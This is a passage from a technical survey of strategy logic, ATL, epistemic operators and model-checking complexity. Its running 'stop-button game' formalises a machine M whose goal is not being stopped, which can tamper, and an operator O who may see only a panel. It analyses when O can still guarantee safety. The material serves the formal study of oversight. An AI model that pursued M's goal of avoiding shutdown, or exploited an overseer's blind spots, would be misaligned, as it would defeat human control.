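To ask for an equilibrium, each agent needs a goal. In the stop-button game, let O's goal be G ¬harm and M's goal be G ¬stopped. An equilibrium exists if

∃x ∃y (O,x)(M,y) [((∃z (O,z) G ¬harm) → G ¬harm) ∧ ((∃z (M,z) G ¬stopped) → G ¬stopped)].

Read aloud, part by part:

- ∃x ∃y: there are strategies x and y such that,
- (O,x)(M,y): when O follows x and M follows y,
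- (∃z (O,z) G ¬harm) → G ¬harm: if O could avoid harm by switching to some strategy z while M keeps to y, then O already avoids it,
- (∃z (M,z) G ¬stopped) → G ¬stopped: and if M could avoid being stopped by switching to some z while O keeps to x, then M already avoids it.

For n agents a₁, …, aₙ with goals ψ₁, …, ψₙ, Mogavero and colleagues use the same pattern, with one implication per agent:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ (a₁,x₁) … (aₙ,xₙ) ⋀ᵢ ((∃y (aᵢ,y) ψᵢ) → ψᵢ).

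The formula is true in "run". If O waits in "run" and presses in "tampering", and M always works, both agents achieve their goals and neither can gain by changing strategy. If M tampers while O follows the same strategy, M is caught and would have done better by working, so this is not an equilibrium. There is also a worse equilibrium in which O presses at once, which achieves O's goal and stops M whatever M does. The formula is true if any equilibrium exists, so it does not distinguish good ones from bad ones.

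A designer can also write a stronger condition, which Chatterjee and colleagues call a winning secure equilibrium. Both players achieve their goals, and neither can switch to a strategy that defeats the other's goal while still achieving its own. The stop-button game has no such equilibrium, because O can always press the button immediately, which defeats M's goal while still achieving O's.

ATL* can indirectly express that a Nash equilibrium exists for two players who take turns. Chatterjee and colleagues translate the claim into one about a common plan that passes only through states from which, if one player deviates, the other has a strategy that defeats the deviator's goal. The resulting formula can be far longer and does not identify the equilibrium strategies. The translation also depends on taking turns, because when players move simultaneously, one may benefit from deviating before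 anyone can respond. Mogavero and colleagues state that ATL* cannot express the existence of an equilibrium among several agents who move at once.

Goals in SL are either achieved or not, and a formula can compare two plays only through the goals each satisfies. *Hyper Strategy Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2024) extends SL to express properties that relate several paths, such as non-interference (secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider observes) and equilibria with graded payoffs. A quantitative version of SL, used for auctions, handles payoffs by giving formulas numerical values.

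### Smaller languages

Checking full SL takes a lot of computation, so Mogavero and colleagues defined three fragments that restrict how formulas use strategies. They use the term "goal" for a temporal formula preceded by a binding for every agent. In all three fragments, a block of quantifiers must introduce every strategy variable in the goals that follow it.

**One-goal strategy logic, SL[1G],** allows a single goal after each block. The translation of ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G ¬harm belongs to it, and so does the formula for the robots' common program. A less familiar example is

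∀x ∃y ∀z (a,x)(b,y)(c,z) X p.

Here b may adapt to a's strategy but must succeed against every strategy of c. ATL* cannot express this second change of quantifier. To prove this, Mogavero and colleagues built two games. In one, p comes true exactly when a and b choose the same action, so b succeeds by copying a. In the other, a has an extra action that lets c defeat every reply by b. The SL[1G] formula is true only in the first game, but every ATL* formula has the same truth value in both. SL[1G] does not allow a strategy to be reused in a second goal, which rules out the formulas given above for supervision and for equilibrium.

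**Boolean-goal strategy logic, SL[BG],** restores that reuse by allowing "and", "or" and "not" between the goals after a block. The supervision requirement fits once all its quantifiers stand in front:

∃x ∃z ∀y ((O,x)(M,y) G ¬harm ∧ (O,x)(M,z) G run).

The equilibrium formula fits after a similar rearrangement. But one goal cannot contain another goal that uses strategies from the same block, so SL[BG] cannot directly express what an agent would achieve by switching to one of those strategies in the middle of a play.

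**Nested-goal strategy logic, SL[NG],** allows this:

∃x ∃y ∃z (O,x)(M,y) G (run ∧ (O,z)(M,y) X stopped).

While O follows x and M follows y, the machine runs forever, but at every moment O could stop it at the next step by switching from x to z. O must still choose z at the start, whereas full SL can put ∃z inside G, so that O chooses a new z at each moment. This makes no difference in the example, because "always press" works as z at every moment. But suppose O should always be able to let the machine run for one more step and then stop it, that is, X (¬stopped ∧ X stopped). No single z can do this at every moment, because if O switches to z now, z must wait now and press one step later, but if O switches one step later, z must wait at that point. O can meet the requirement by choosing a new z at each moment.

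In return for its restrictions, SL[1G] is no harder to check than ATL*, in terms of worst-case complexity.

The extra expressive power also rules out a complete set of axioms that a computer could list, whereas Pauly could give coalition logic a complete set. In *Exact Complexity of the Satisfiability Problem for Strategy Logic*, Pshenitsyn (2026) proved that deciding whether an SL formula is true in at least one model is as hard as deciding truth in second-order arithmetic, the theory of natural numbers and sets of them. A strategy assigns an action to each of infinitely many histories, so it can encode an arbitrary set of numbers. Satisfiability is equally hard for SL[BG], even when X is its only temporal operator. The result settled a question that had reopened in 2025, when Catta, Galimullin and Murano found a gap in an earlier proof.

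### Strategies that depend on what never happens

When a formula begins with ∀y ∃x, the choice of x may depend on y. Under the semantics above, it may depend on the whole of y, including what y would do after histories that never arise. Consider this formula in the state "run":

∀w ∀y ∃x ((O,x)(M,y) X stopped ↔ (O,w)(M,y) F tampering).

The formula means that for every policy w that O might have followed and every strategy y of M, O has a strategy x that stops the machine at the first step if and only if M would eventually have tampered under w. The formula is true because w and y together determine whether M would have tampered, so x can be "press" if M would have and "wait" if not.

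No real operator could supervise in this way. Suppose w always waits, and compare an M that works forever with one that works once and then tampers. The two are indistinguishable at the first step, yet x must wait against the first and press against the second. To act as the formula requires, O would have to know what M would do in a situation that pressing prevents.

Gardy, Bouyer and Markey (2017), in *Dependences in Strategy Logic*, compare this classic semantics with stricter ones. In the elementary semantics, which Mogavero and colleagues had introduced, the action that x prescribes after a history may depend only on what the strategies quantified before x do along that same history. The operator formula and its negation are both false under this semantics. The negation would require a w and a y for which every x gives the wrong answer, but for any w and y, either pressing or waiting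 is right. Gardy and colleagues used a small one-player game to show that a formula and its negation can both be false. Under this semantics, therefore, a model checker's finding that a formula is false does not imply that its negation is true.

They also proposed a timeline semantics, in which a strategy may also depend on what all the universally quantified strategies did earlier in the history, even those quantified later in the formula. They consider this more natural for agents that decide based on what they have observed. The operator formula still fails under this semantics, because at the first step there is no earlier behavior for a strategy to depend on.

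Gardy and colleagues found that all three semantics agree on formulas with a single block of quantifiers and a single goal, and that either such a formula or its negation always holds. Mogavero and colleagues had already used the agreement between the classic and elementary semantics to limit the computation needed to check SL[1G], since a procedure can then choose actions one history at a time without considering whole strategies. The semantics can differ as soon as "and" or "or" joins two goals, contrary to an earlier published claim.

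Whether the unrestricted dependence is a fault depends on what x stands for. If x is a controller that someone intends to build, it must work from what it can observe, so a formula may be true under the classic semantics even though nobody could build the controller it describes. But x may also be used only for analysis. For example, a game has no Nash equilibrium if, for every combination of strategies, some agent would do better by switching to another strategy. Finding that strategy may require knowing how the other agents would respond to moves that nobody makes, which an analyst who has all the strategies written down knows.

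## What changes when agents see only part of the situation?

All the guarantees so far assume that agents know which state they are in. O could wait in "run" and press in "tampering" because O saw the tampering begin. Now suppose O sees only a control panel, which shows "on" until the machine stops or does harm. The rules of the game stay the same, but "run" and "tampering" look alike to O.

### Local states and knowledge

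Computer scientists often model such limits with interpreted systems, a framework that Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi set out in their 1995 book *Reasoning About Knowledge*. As Jamroga and Penczek explain in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent has its own set of local states, and a global state lists one local state for every agent. Two global states are indistinguishable to an agent if that agent's local state is the same in both. In the stop-button game, O's local state is what the panel shows, and M's is what M is doing. The global state "run" is then the pair (on, working) and "tampering" is the pair (on, tampering), so O has the same local state in both.

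A concurrent game structure can represent these limits with a relation ∼ₐ for each agent a, where q ∼ₐ q′ means that a cannot tell state q from state q′. An agent must have the same actions available in states it cannot tell apart, since otherwise the available actions would help it distinguish them.

Agent a knows φ, written K_a φ, if φ is true in every state that a cannot distinguish from the actual one. In "tampering", the blinded O does not know that tampering has begun, but does know that no harm has occurred yet. For groups there are three further operators:

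- E_A φ, mutual knowledge: every member of A knows φ.
- D_A φ, distributed knowledge: the members of A would know φ if they pooled their information. Formally, φ is true in every state that all members fail to distinguish from the actual one.
- C_A φ, common knowledge: everyone in A knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Jamroga and Penczek give an example with two robots that push a carriage between positions 0, 1 and 2. Robot 1 sees only the floor's colour, so it confuses positions 0 and 2. Robot 2 feels only the floor's texture, so it confuses 0 and 1. At position 0, neither robot knows where the carriage is, but they have distributed knowledge of its position. At position 2, both know that the carriage is not at 1. This is not common knowledge, because robot 1 cannot exclude position 0, and at position 0 robot 2 could not exclude position 1.

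Specifying the dining cryptographers protocol, which David Chaum devised in the 1980s, requires these operators. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or an outside agency has paid for their dinner. They want to find out which, without revealing who paid if it was one of them. Each pair tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, except that a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite of the truth. If all three tell the truth, the number of "different" announcements is even, so an odd number means that one of them paid. A cryptographer who did not pay cannot tell which of the other two lied, because that depends on the coin that only those two can see.

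If cryptographer 3 paid, the following should hold at the end:

C_{1,2,3}(paid₁ ∨ paid₂ ∨ paid₃) ∧ ¬K₁ paid₃ ∧ ¬K₂ paid₃.

It is common knowledge that one of the three cryptographers paid, and neither of the other two knows who. An LTL formula cannot express that they don't know, because what cryptographer 1 fails to know depends on other runs that would have looked the same to her. The protocol doesn't protect the payer if the other two share what they know. If cryptographer 3 paid, cryptographers 1 and 2 each know that they did not pay themselves, so they have distributed knowledge that cryptographer 3 did, written D_{1,2} paid₃. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (2018) cites 2004 work by van der Meyden and Su that used model checking to study what the cryptographers know.

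### Why adding knowledge to ATL was not enough

*Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2003) added operators for individual, mutual and common knowledge to ATL, producing alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL). For example, the formula K_a φ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_b φ means that if a knows φ, then a can make sure that b eventually knows it too. The worst-case complexity of checking an ATEL formula is no higher than that of checking an ATL formula. But ATEL still defines a strategy as a function of the full history of global states, so an agent's strategy can use information that the agent doesn't have.

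*Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, 2015) illustrates the consequence with a bank robbery. Every morning a guard sets the code of a vault to 0 or 1. Later a robber, who does not know the code, enters one digit. The right digit opens the vault and the wrong one sets off an alarm. In ATEL, the robber can guarantee getting in, because "enter 0 if the code is 0, and 1 if it is 1" counts as a strategy. Adding a knowledge operator in front does not fix this. Before the guard sets the code, the robber knows exactly which state the system is in, so it is also true in ATEL that he knows he can get in.

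The blinded O is in the same position. "Safe" abbreviates ¬harm ∧ ¬(stopped early). In ATEL, ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G safe is true in both "run" and "tampering" because of a strategy that treats the two states differently. K_O ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G safe is therefore also true, although O cannot carry out the strategy because it cannot tell the two states apart.

Jamroga pointed out in 2003, in *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic*, that an ATEL agent can use the whole current state when choosing a strategy, even if the agent is supposed to be uncertain about it. Herzig and Troquard, in *Knowing How to Play*, attributed ATEL's counterintuitive properties to agents making different choices in worlds they cannot tell apart.

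### Uniform strategies

Most later semantics allow only uniform strategies. A memoryless strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action in any two states that the agent cannot distinguish. With perfect recall, a strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action after any two histories that look the same to the agent. Two histories look the same if they have the same length and the agent cannot distinguish their corresponding states at any step. The agent can therefore always count the steps. A joint strategy is uniform if each member's strategy is uniform.

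If O is blinded and memoryless, O must either always press or always wait when the panel shows "on". From "run", pressing stops the machine early, and waiting leads to harm if M tampers. Perfect recall does not help, because O gets the same reading at every step while the machine is on and can only count the readings. Every strategy then amounts to waiting a fixed number of steps before pressing, or never pressing. If O presses, M may have worked all along, and the stop comes too early. If O never presses, M can tamper and cause harm. So ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G safe is false in "run", with or without memory. O can still guarantee G ¬harm by pressing at once or, with perfect recall, by waiting once and then pressing.

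Researchers label the four usual combinations of information and memory with two letters. The first is I for perfect information or i for imperfect information, and the second is R for perfect recall or r for no recall. The stop-button game gives a different result for each combination. The table shows which of two goals O can guarantee from "run", given that O knows the game starts there. One goal is G safe. The other, introduced earlier, is to let the machine run for one more step and then stop it, X ¬stopped ∧ F stopped.

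| | Perfect recall | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | IR: both goals | Ir: only G safe |
| Imperfect information | iR: only X ¬stopped ∧ F stopped | ir: neither goal |

With perfect recall, the blinded O achieves the second goal by waiting once and then pressing, which requires counting but no view of M.

The appropriate combination depends on the agents. A memoryless agent can still use any past information that the designer records in its local state. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) describes uniform memoryless strategies as a standard semantics and directly relevant to practical tools such as the model checker MCMAS.

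### What no longer works

With perfect information, memory makes no difference to ATL formulas, but with imperfect information it does. Jamroga gives the example of a doctor whose patient has symptoms that fit two diseases. Each needs a different treatment, and a blood test would show which one the patient has. A doctor with perfect recall can order the test, remember the result and give the right treatment, so ⟨⟨doctor⟩⟩F cured is true. A memoryless doctor has no such strategy, because the symptoms look the same after the test as before it, so the doctor has to repeat the earlier action.

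The memoryless doctor can nevertheless guarantee ⟨⟨doctor⟩⟩X ⟨⟨doctor⟩⟩F cured. The doctor first orders the test. After seeing the result, the doctor can adopt a new plan to give the matching treatment whenever those symptoms appear. So a memoryless agent may be able to reach a position from which it can win, yet have no single strategy that wins from the start.

The ATL algorithm assumes that abilities at successive steps can always be combined into one strategy, which is false when agents see only part of the situation. In the stop-button game, the algorithm would still find that O can guarantee G safe from "run", by waiting in "run" and pressing in "tampering", but the blinded O cannot follow that strategy. A correct procedure has to search for a uniform strategy as a whole. This makes checking harder and, for coalitions with perfect recall, undecidable in general, as the next section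 explains.

Bulling and Jamroga (2014) examined which formulas are true in every state of every model under each combination of perfect or imperfect information with perfect recall or no memory. All four combinations give different sets of formulas for ATL*, while for ATL only the two with perfect information give the same set.

Perfect recall becomes more complicated when one strategic claim is nested inside another, because the standard semantics evaluates the inner claim from the current state alone, as if the agents had seen nothing before it. *ATL∗ With Truly Perfect Recall*, by Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, illustrates this with a shell game. A shuffler places a ball in one of two open shells and turns them over, and the guesser, who has seen where the ball went, picks a shell. The guesser can guarantee a win from the start. Under the standard semantics, however, the shuffler can bring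 about a state in which the guesser cannot guarantee a win. The paper instead evaluates formulas on the whole history, so that earlier observations still count.

The two versions agree when agents have perfect information or when an ability requires only that some uniform strategy succeeds from the actual state. They can differ if the agent must also be able to tell which strategy will succeed. The choice between them then matters for requirements about giving someone an ability or taking it away. In *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, the same researchers list several such requirements, including that a football robot should pass the ball in a way that lets its teammate score.

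### Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which one it is

The blinded O cannot stay safe forever, but it can keep the next state safe by waiting if the machine is in "run" and by pressing if it is in "tampering". O knows that the machine is in one of these two states, so it knows that some action avoids both harm and an early stop. But neither action does so in both states, so O does not know which one to choose.

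The two kinds of knowledge differ in the order of "knows" and "there is". Jamroga compares this with a murder case, where someone may know that there is a murderer without there being anyone they know to be the murderer. Philosophers call knowing that there is a murderer *de dicto* knowledge, and knowing who it is *de re* knowledge.

An agent's ability to achieve a goal can be objective or subjective. It is objective if the agent has a uniform strategy that succeeds from the actual state, and subjective if one uniform strategy succeeds from every state the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. An agent with subjective ability can identify the right strategy by itself, while an observer who sees everything can recognise an objective ability. The earlier table of goals used the objective reading. Under the subjective reading, the blinded O cannot guarantee X ¬stopped ∧ F stopped even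 with perfect recall, because waiting once and then pressing would fail if the game had started in "tampering".

Jamroga orders these claims into four levels, each of which implies the ones before it. The blinded O provides an example for every level:

| Goal and actual state | Some strategy, uniform or not | Objective ability | O knows that a uniform strategy exists | O knows which one it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
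| G safe in "run" | yes | no | no | no |
| G safe in "tampering" | yes | yes | no | no |
| X safe in "run" or "tampering" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| G ¬harm in "run" or "tampering" | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the second row, O could stay safe forever by pressing now. But O does not know that a uniform strategy for this exists, because O cannot rule out that the state is "run", where there is no such strategy.

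The last column matters for an operator who must act alone. Objective ability is enough if someone else can tell the operator what to do. A requirement that mentions only "the ability to stop the machine safely" does not specify which kind of ability is needed.

Standard ATL has no good way to express all four levels. The operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ combines "there is a strategy" with "on every outcome", so a knowledge operator can go before both or after both, but not between them. Many versions of ATL for imperfect information build the subjective reading into ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. That covers the last column, but objective ability then needs a separate operator.

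In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes instead evaluate formulas in sets of states. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a set if one uniform strategy of A achieves ψ from every state in the set. Their operator for constructive knowledge, written 𝕂_O here, evaluates a formula in the set of all states that O cannot distinguish from the actual one. Ordinary knowledge, K_O, requires the formula to hold in each of those states separately. In "run", K_O ⟨⟨O⟩⟩X safe is true because each of the two states has an action that makes the next state safe, but 𝕂_O ⟨⟨O⟩⟩X safe is false because no single action does so from both.

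Strategy logic already has separate symbols for choosing a strategy and for following it, so a knowledge operator can go between them. Huang and van der Meyden take a related approach in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014). They make each agent's strategy part of the global state, which lets a formula refer to the strategy an agent is actually using.

### Groups that cannot coordinate

Suppose an auditor joins O. The auditor always sees whether M is tampering but has no button. The two have distributed knowledge of the state at every moment, but together they still cannot guarantee G safe, because each member's strategy has to be uniform and O still sees only the panel.

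Some semantics let a joint strategy depend on everything the coalition's members collectively know, which would make the claim true. Jamroga notes that this assumes free and unlimited communication while the strategy is under way, and calls such coalitions single agents in disguise. The outcome of the stop-button game depends on this assumption, because if a warning from the auditor took one step to arrive, it would reach O only after the harm had occurred.

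Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, study a more extreme pair of agents. One acts without any information about the state. The other sees the state but can neither act nor observe the first agent's actions. Farestam and Gurov prove that the state can never become common knowledge between the two agents.

In an example from Jamroga, a company wants to start production but cannot tell whether the market is bad, favours small firms, or is an oligopoly. One outside expert can recognise only the oligopoly, and another only the bad market. When the market favours small firms, neither expert alone can name a successful strategy, but together they can rule out the other two conditions and advise the company. In a bad market, even together they cannot identify a memoryless strategy that leads to success, but they can tell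 the company what to do first and advise it again at the next step.

A group can fail to coordinate even when every agent knows the full state. Hawke's *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* describes two generals who will defeat an enemy if they attack at the same time, but who cannot communicate and have not agreed whether to attack at dawn or at dusk. According to coalition logic and ATL, the generals can guarantee victory because a winning joint strategy exists. But there are two such strategies, and the generals lose if each follows a different one. Hawke concludes that these logics tacitly assume reliable communication within a coalition.

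He therefore adds a second ability operator for two agents who cannot communicate. Each may assume that the other will avoid any action that is certain to defeat their common goal. If the goal is "victory at dawn", an attack at dusk is certain to fail, so both generals attack at dawn and succeed. If the goal is simply "victory", neither hour is certain to fail, and they don't know which to choose. The generals can guarantee victory at dawn but not victory, although the first implies the second. So monotonicity, one of Pauly's axioms for coalition logic, fails for Hawke's operator, and so does superadditivity.

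A convention can solve the generals' problem. Jamroga suggests that a group agree beforehand on a ranking of its joint strategies and always follow the highest-ranked one that succeeds. For this to work without further communication, the group must have common knowledge of which strategies succeed. If each member knows this only privately, one may doubt that another will pick the same strategy.

Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, show that what agents can achieve can depend on what they know about each other's strategies. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, and cards must be played in ascending order. Suppose player a sees that b holds a 1 and c holds a 2. Telling b about the 1 would get one card played, but a can get both played by telling c about the 2, if a follows a rule of giving this hint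 only when b holds a 1 and b knows the rule. After the hint, b works out that she has a 1 and plays it, and c then plays the 2. Before giving the hint, a must also know that b knows the rule, since otherwise a cannot count on b to play the 1.

Agreement on a common value requires even more. In another example from Sierra Miranda and Studer, agents a and b start with the values 0 and 1, and both values are common knowledge. Agent a settles on the smaller value without announcing the choice. They prove that a's choice is common knowledge exactly when a's strategy is common knowledge.

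## How hard are these properties to check?

Anyone can check the claims about the stop-button game by hand, because it has only five states. Larger systems need an algorithm, and its running time depends on the logic, what the agents see and remember, and how the designer represents the model. Checking an ATL property with perfect information takes time proportional to the size of an explicit model. For coalitions with imperfect information and perfect recall, no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

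### Complexity classes

A complexity class contains the problems that an algorithm can solve within a limit on time or memory that grows with the input size n. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. These are worst-case measures, so particular inputs may be much easier. The timings below assume a billion steps per second.

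- **P (polynomial time):** the number of steps is at most a fixed power of n, such as n². For n = 1,000 that is a million steps, or a thousandth of a second.
- **NP:** every "yes" has a certificate, such as a strategy, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the certificate may take much longer. The class Δ₂ᴾ allows a polynomial-time algorithm to get immediate answers to NP questions along the way.
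- **PSPACE:** the memory is polynomial, but the time may be exponential.
- **EXPTIME:** the time is exponential, such as 2ⁿ. This is about one second for n = 30 and about 37 years for n = 60.
- **NEXP:** this is like NP, but the certificate may be exponentially long. P^NEXP allows a polynomial-time algorithm immediate answers to NEXP questions. AEXP(poly) allows exponential time with polynomially many switches between "there is" and "for all".
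- **2EXPTIME:** the time is doubly exponential, such as 2^(2ⁿ). This is about four seconds for n = 5 and almost 600 years for n = 6.
- **Non-elementary:** no tower of exponentials of fixed height is enough, because the height grows with n. A tower of four 2s equals 65,536, and a tower of five 2s is a number with nearly 20,000 digits.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm solves it for all inputs, however long it runs.

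The table uses two model formats. An explicit model lists every state and transition, as the table for the stop-button game did. A succinct model consists of variables and rules that generate the states. Equilibria, chance and budgets make checking harder in other ways, which later sections cover.

| Logic | Information | Memory | Model format | Complexity of model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
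| ATL | perfect | makes no difference | explicit | P, linear in the model and in the formula |
| ATL | perfect | makes no difference | succinct | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL* | perfect | perfect recall | explicit | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| SL[1G] | perfect | perfect recall | explicit | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| SL | perfect | perfect recall | explicit | non-elementary in the formula, polynomial in the model |
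| ATL | imperfect | memoryless | explicit | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| ATL* | imperfect | memoryless | explicit | PSPACE-complete |
| SL with knowledge operators | imperfect | memoryless | explicit | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL and ATL* | imperfect | memoryless | succinct | P^NEXP-complete |
| SL with knowledge operators | imperfect | memoryless | succinct | AEXP(poly)-complete |
| ATL and ATL* | imperfect | perfect recall | either | undecidable |

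### Where the cost comes from

Alur and colleagues give an algorithm that checks an ATL formula in O(m·l) time, where m is the number of transitions in the model and l is the length of the formula. The stop-button game has 20 transitions, since each of its five states has four combinations of actions. With ten agents and two actions each, a single state has 1,024 transitions. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* points out that m can grow exponentially with the number of agents, so a running time linear in m is useful only when there are few agents. If the modeller describes the transitions with Boolean formulas instead of listing them, the problem becomes Δ₃ᴾ-complete, one level above Δ₂ᴾ in the polynomial hierarchy.

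Model checking takes less computation when fairness assumptions are in the model rather than in the formula. The fair controller of the railway crossing needed an ATL* formula, but Alur and colleagues also let the model exclude unfair paths. Weak fairness excludes paths on which a choice stays available from some point on but nobody ever takes it, and ATL model checking still takes polynomial time. Strong fairness also excludes paths on which a choice becomes available again and again but nobody takes it after some point, and checking then needs at most polynomial memory.

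The double exponential in ATL* comes from the automaton that tracks progress towards the goal. Suppose a machine sends codes of n bits each, and the goal is that its final code repeats an earlier one. A short formula can express this by comparing the codes bit by bit. But a deterministic automaton reads the path only once, and any code could turn out to be the final one, so its state has to record the whole set of codes sent so far. There are 2ⁿ codes and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets, which is more than four billion for five-bit codes.

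No algorithm for ATL* model checking can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case. Alur and colleagues show that the problem includes LTL synthesis, the modern form of Church's question, which is itself 2EXPTIME-complete. To find out whether some system satisfies an LTL formula ψ for all inputs, one can check ⟨⟨system⟩⟩ψ in a model that admits every possible input and output. The doubly exponential growth comes from the length of the formula. For a fixed formula, the time is polynomial in the size of the model.

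Quantifying over strategies makes strategy logic harder to check. All possible histories form an infinite tree, and a strategy labels every node with an action. The algorithm of Mogavero and colleagues builds an automaton that reads such labelled trees. To handle ∃x, the automaton has to guess the labels of x instead of reading them. It runs in many copies at once, and all copies must use the same guesses, which can make the automaton exponentially larger. If ∀ and ∃ alternate, each enlargement starts from the already enlarged automaton, so its size can grow as a tower of exponentials.

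Mogavero and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth, since the problem gets harder with each alternation of quantifiers. Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2020) measure the growth more exactly in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information*. They define the simulation depth k of a formula, which reflects how many of these enlargements it requires, and prove that checking takes time given by a tower of k + 1 exponentials. Formulas of practical interest often have low simulation depth. The formula for a Nash equilibrium, for instance, needs only one change from ∃ to ∀ once all its quantifiers are moved to the front.

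The fragment SL[1G] avoids the tower of exponentials because, as explained earlier, a procedure can choose its actions one history at a time. The automaton's size is then exponential in the size of the formula, however often the quantifiers alternate, and testing whether the automaton accepts anything adds a second exponential. For SL[BG], which allows "and" and "or" between goals, Mogavero and colleagues showed only that the complexity lies between 2EXPTIME and non-elementary time.

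With imperfect information and memoryless strategies, the hard part is finding a uniform strategy. An agent with 40 distinguishable situations and two actions in each has about a trillion uniform strategies. A given strategy is easy to check by deleting every transition it rules out and testing the remaining graph with the methods for CTL. Checking a single claim ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p or ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p is therefore in NP, with the strategy as certificate. If a formula nests strategic claims, the algorithm must settle the inner ones first, which puts the problem in Δ₂ᴾ.

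For ATL*, the remaining graph must be checked against an LTL formula, which raises the complexity to PSPACE. This is still far below the 2EXPTIME complexity of ATL* with perfect information and perfect recall. The difference is due to memory, because a memoryless strategy is a finite list of actions, while a perfect-recall strategy must choose an action for each of infinitely many histories.

### Thirty variables and a billion states

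All the figures for explicit models count the states as part of the input, but designers usually describe a system with variables instead of listing its states. Thirty yes-or-no variables have 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion states. Thirteen copies of the stop-button game running side by side have 1.2 billion states, but their description is only 13 times as long as the description of one copy. Computer scientists call this the state-explosion problem. An algorithm that is linear in the number of states is therefore exponential in the length of such a description.

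In *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, Bulling, Dix and Jamroga distinguish three kinds of input: full lists of states and transitions, lists of states with a compact description of the transitions, and programs that generate both. With programs as input, even one step of play is hard to check. Alur and colleagues note that deciding whether some next state satisfies φ is then an NP problem. With only two players, computing ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ may take polynomial space or even nondeterministic exponential time.

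In 2006, Wiebe van der Hoek, Alessio Lomuscio and Michael Wooldridge studied perfect-information systems described in a simplified version of the input language of the model checker Mocha. They found that the complexity of model checking rises from polynomial time to EXPTIME-complete for ATL and to PSPACE-complete for coalition logic. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, October 2026) settled the main cases for imperfect information and memoryless strategies.

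The problem is P^NEXP-complete for ATL and ATL* under the objective reading. An agent that sees 30 yes-or-no variables can face about a billion different observations, and its strategy needs an action for each. The strategy is therefore an exponentially long certificate, which accounts for the NEXP part. The rest of the complexity comes from nested strategic claims.

The proof starts from the problem of finding the final bit of a logical formula's solution, where the formula has several open bits and the solution is the one that comes last in dictionary order. An algorithm can fix the bits from left to right, but each bit requires an NEXP question that depends on the earlier answers. He and colleagues turn this into a game with one stage per bit. At each stage, a coalition claims values for the earlier bits, and a challenger may test any of them. If the coalition claimed a 1, it must go on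 to win from that bit's stage. If it claimed a 0, the claim is correct only if the coalition has no winning strategy from that stage. The ATL formula expresses this condition by nesting a negated strategic claim inside another.

The result corrects a 2015 paper by Xiaowei Huang, Qingliang Chen and Kaile Su, which classified the problem as NEXP-complete. Each half of their proof contained a mistake. To show that the problem is NEXP-hard, they used a formula about a single step, but objective one-step claims need only polynomial space to check. To show that it is in NEXP, they described an exponential-time procedure that switches polynomially many times between "there is" and "for all", which proves only that the problem is in AEXP(poly).

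Other results in this area have also needed correction. Bulling and colleagues withdrew two theorems from their survey in an erratum, and the first algorithm that Mogavero and colleagues published for strategy logic turned out to work only for SL[1G].

On succinct models, checking even one-step coalition logic is P^NEXP-complete under the subjective reading, compared with PSPACE-complete under the objective one. The objective reading depends only on the actions in the current state, while the subjective reading requires the same joint strategy to succeed in every state that some coalition member considers possible. The other members may observe something different in those states, so the check has to consider many entries of their strategies together.

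Model checking has the same complexity for ATL and ATL* on succinct models, but not on explicit ones. Building the explicit model from a succinct one already takes exponential time, and handling the automaton for the temporal goal stays within that bound. He et al. suggest that the difference on explicit models may explain why the model checker MCMAS supports memoryless ATL but not ATL*, and that this choice may be worth reconsidering. Their bounds hold for an abstract format built from Boolean formulas, and they leave the link to the input languages of actual tools for future work.

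### Why perfect recall can make checking impossible

Properties of one agent with imperfect information and perfect recall can still be checked by tracking the set of states that the agent considers possible. The blinded O starts with the set {run}. If O waits and the panel still shows "on", the set becomes {run, tampering}, and it stays the same for as long as O waits and the panel shows "on". No single action is safe in both states, so O cannot guarantee G safe. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets. Berthon and colleagues cite John Reif's result that deciding whether one player can reach a goal against an opponent is EXPTIME-complete in this setting, but takes polynomial time with perfect information.

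With two cooperating agents who see different things, tracking sets of states is no longer enough. What each agent should do depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other has observed, and so on. Alur and colleagues announced in their work on ATL that the problem is undecidable, citing an unpublished argument by Mihalis Yannakakis. Many researchers repeated the claim before *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gave the first published formal proof.

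Given any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, one can construct a game with three agents in which ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true exactly if the machine runs forever. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, so no algorithm can check this formula in every game.

The game has finitely many states, so a single state cannot store the tape. Dima and Ţiplea spread the tape over histories. Agent 3's choices create many possible histories of the same length, each representing one tape cell or a separator between cells. Together, these histories encode the whole tape, and the histories two steps longer encode the tape after the machine's next move.

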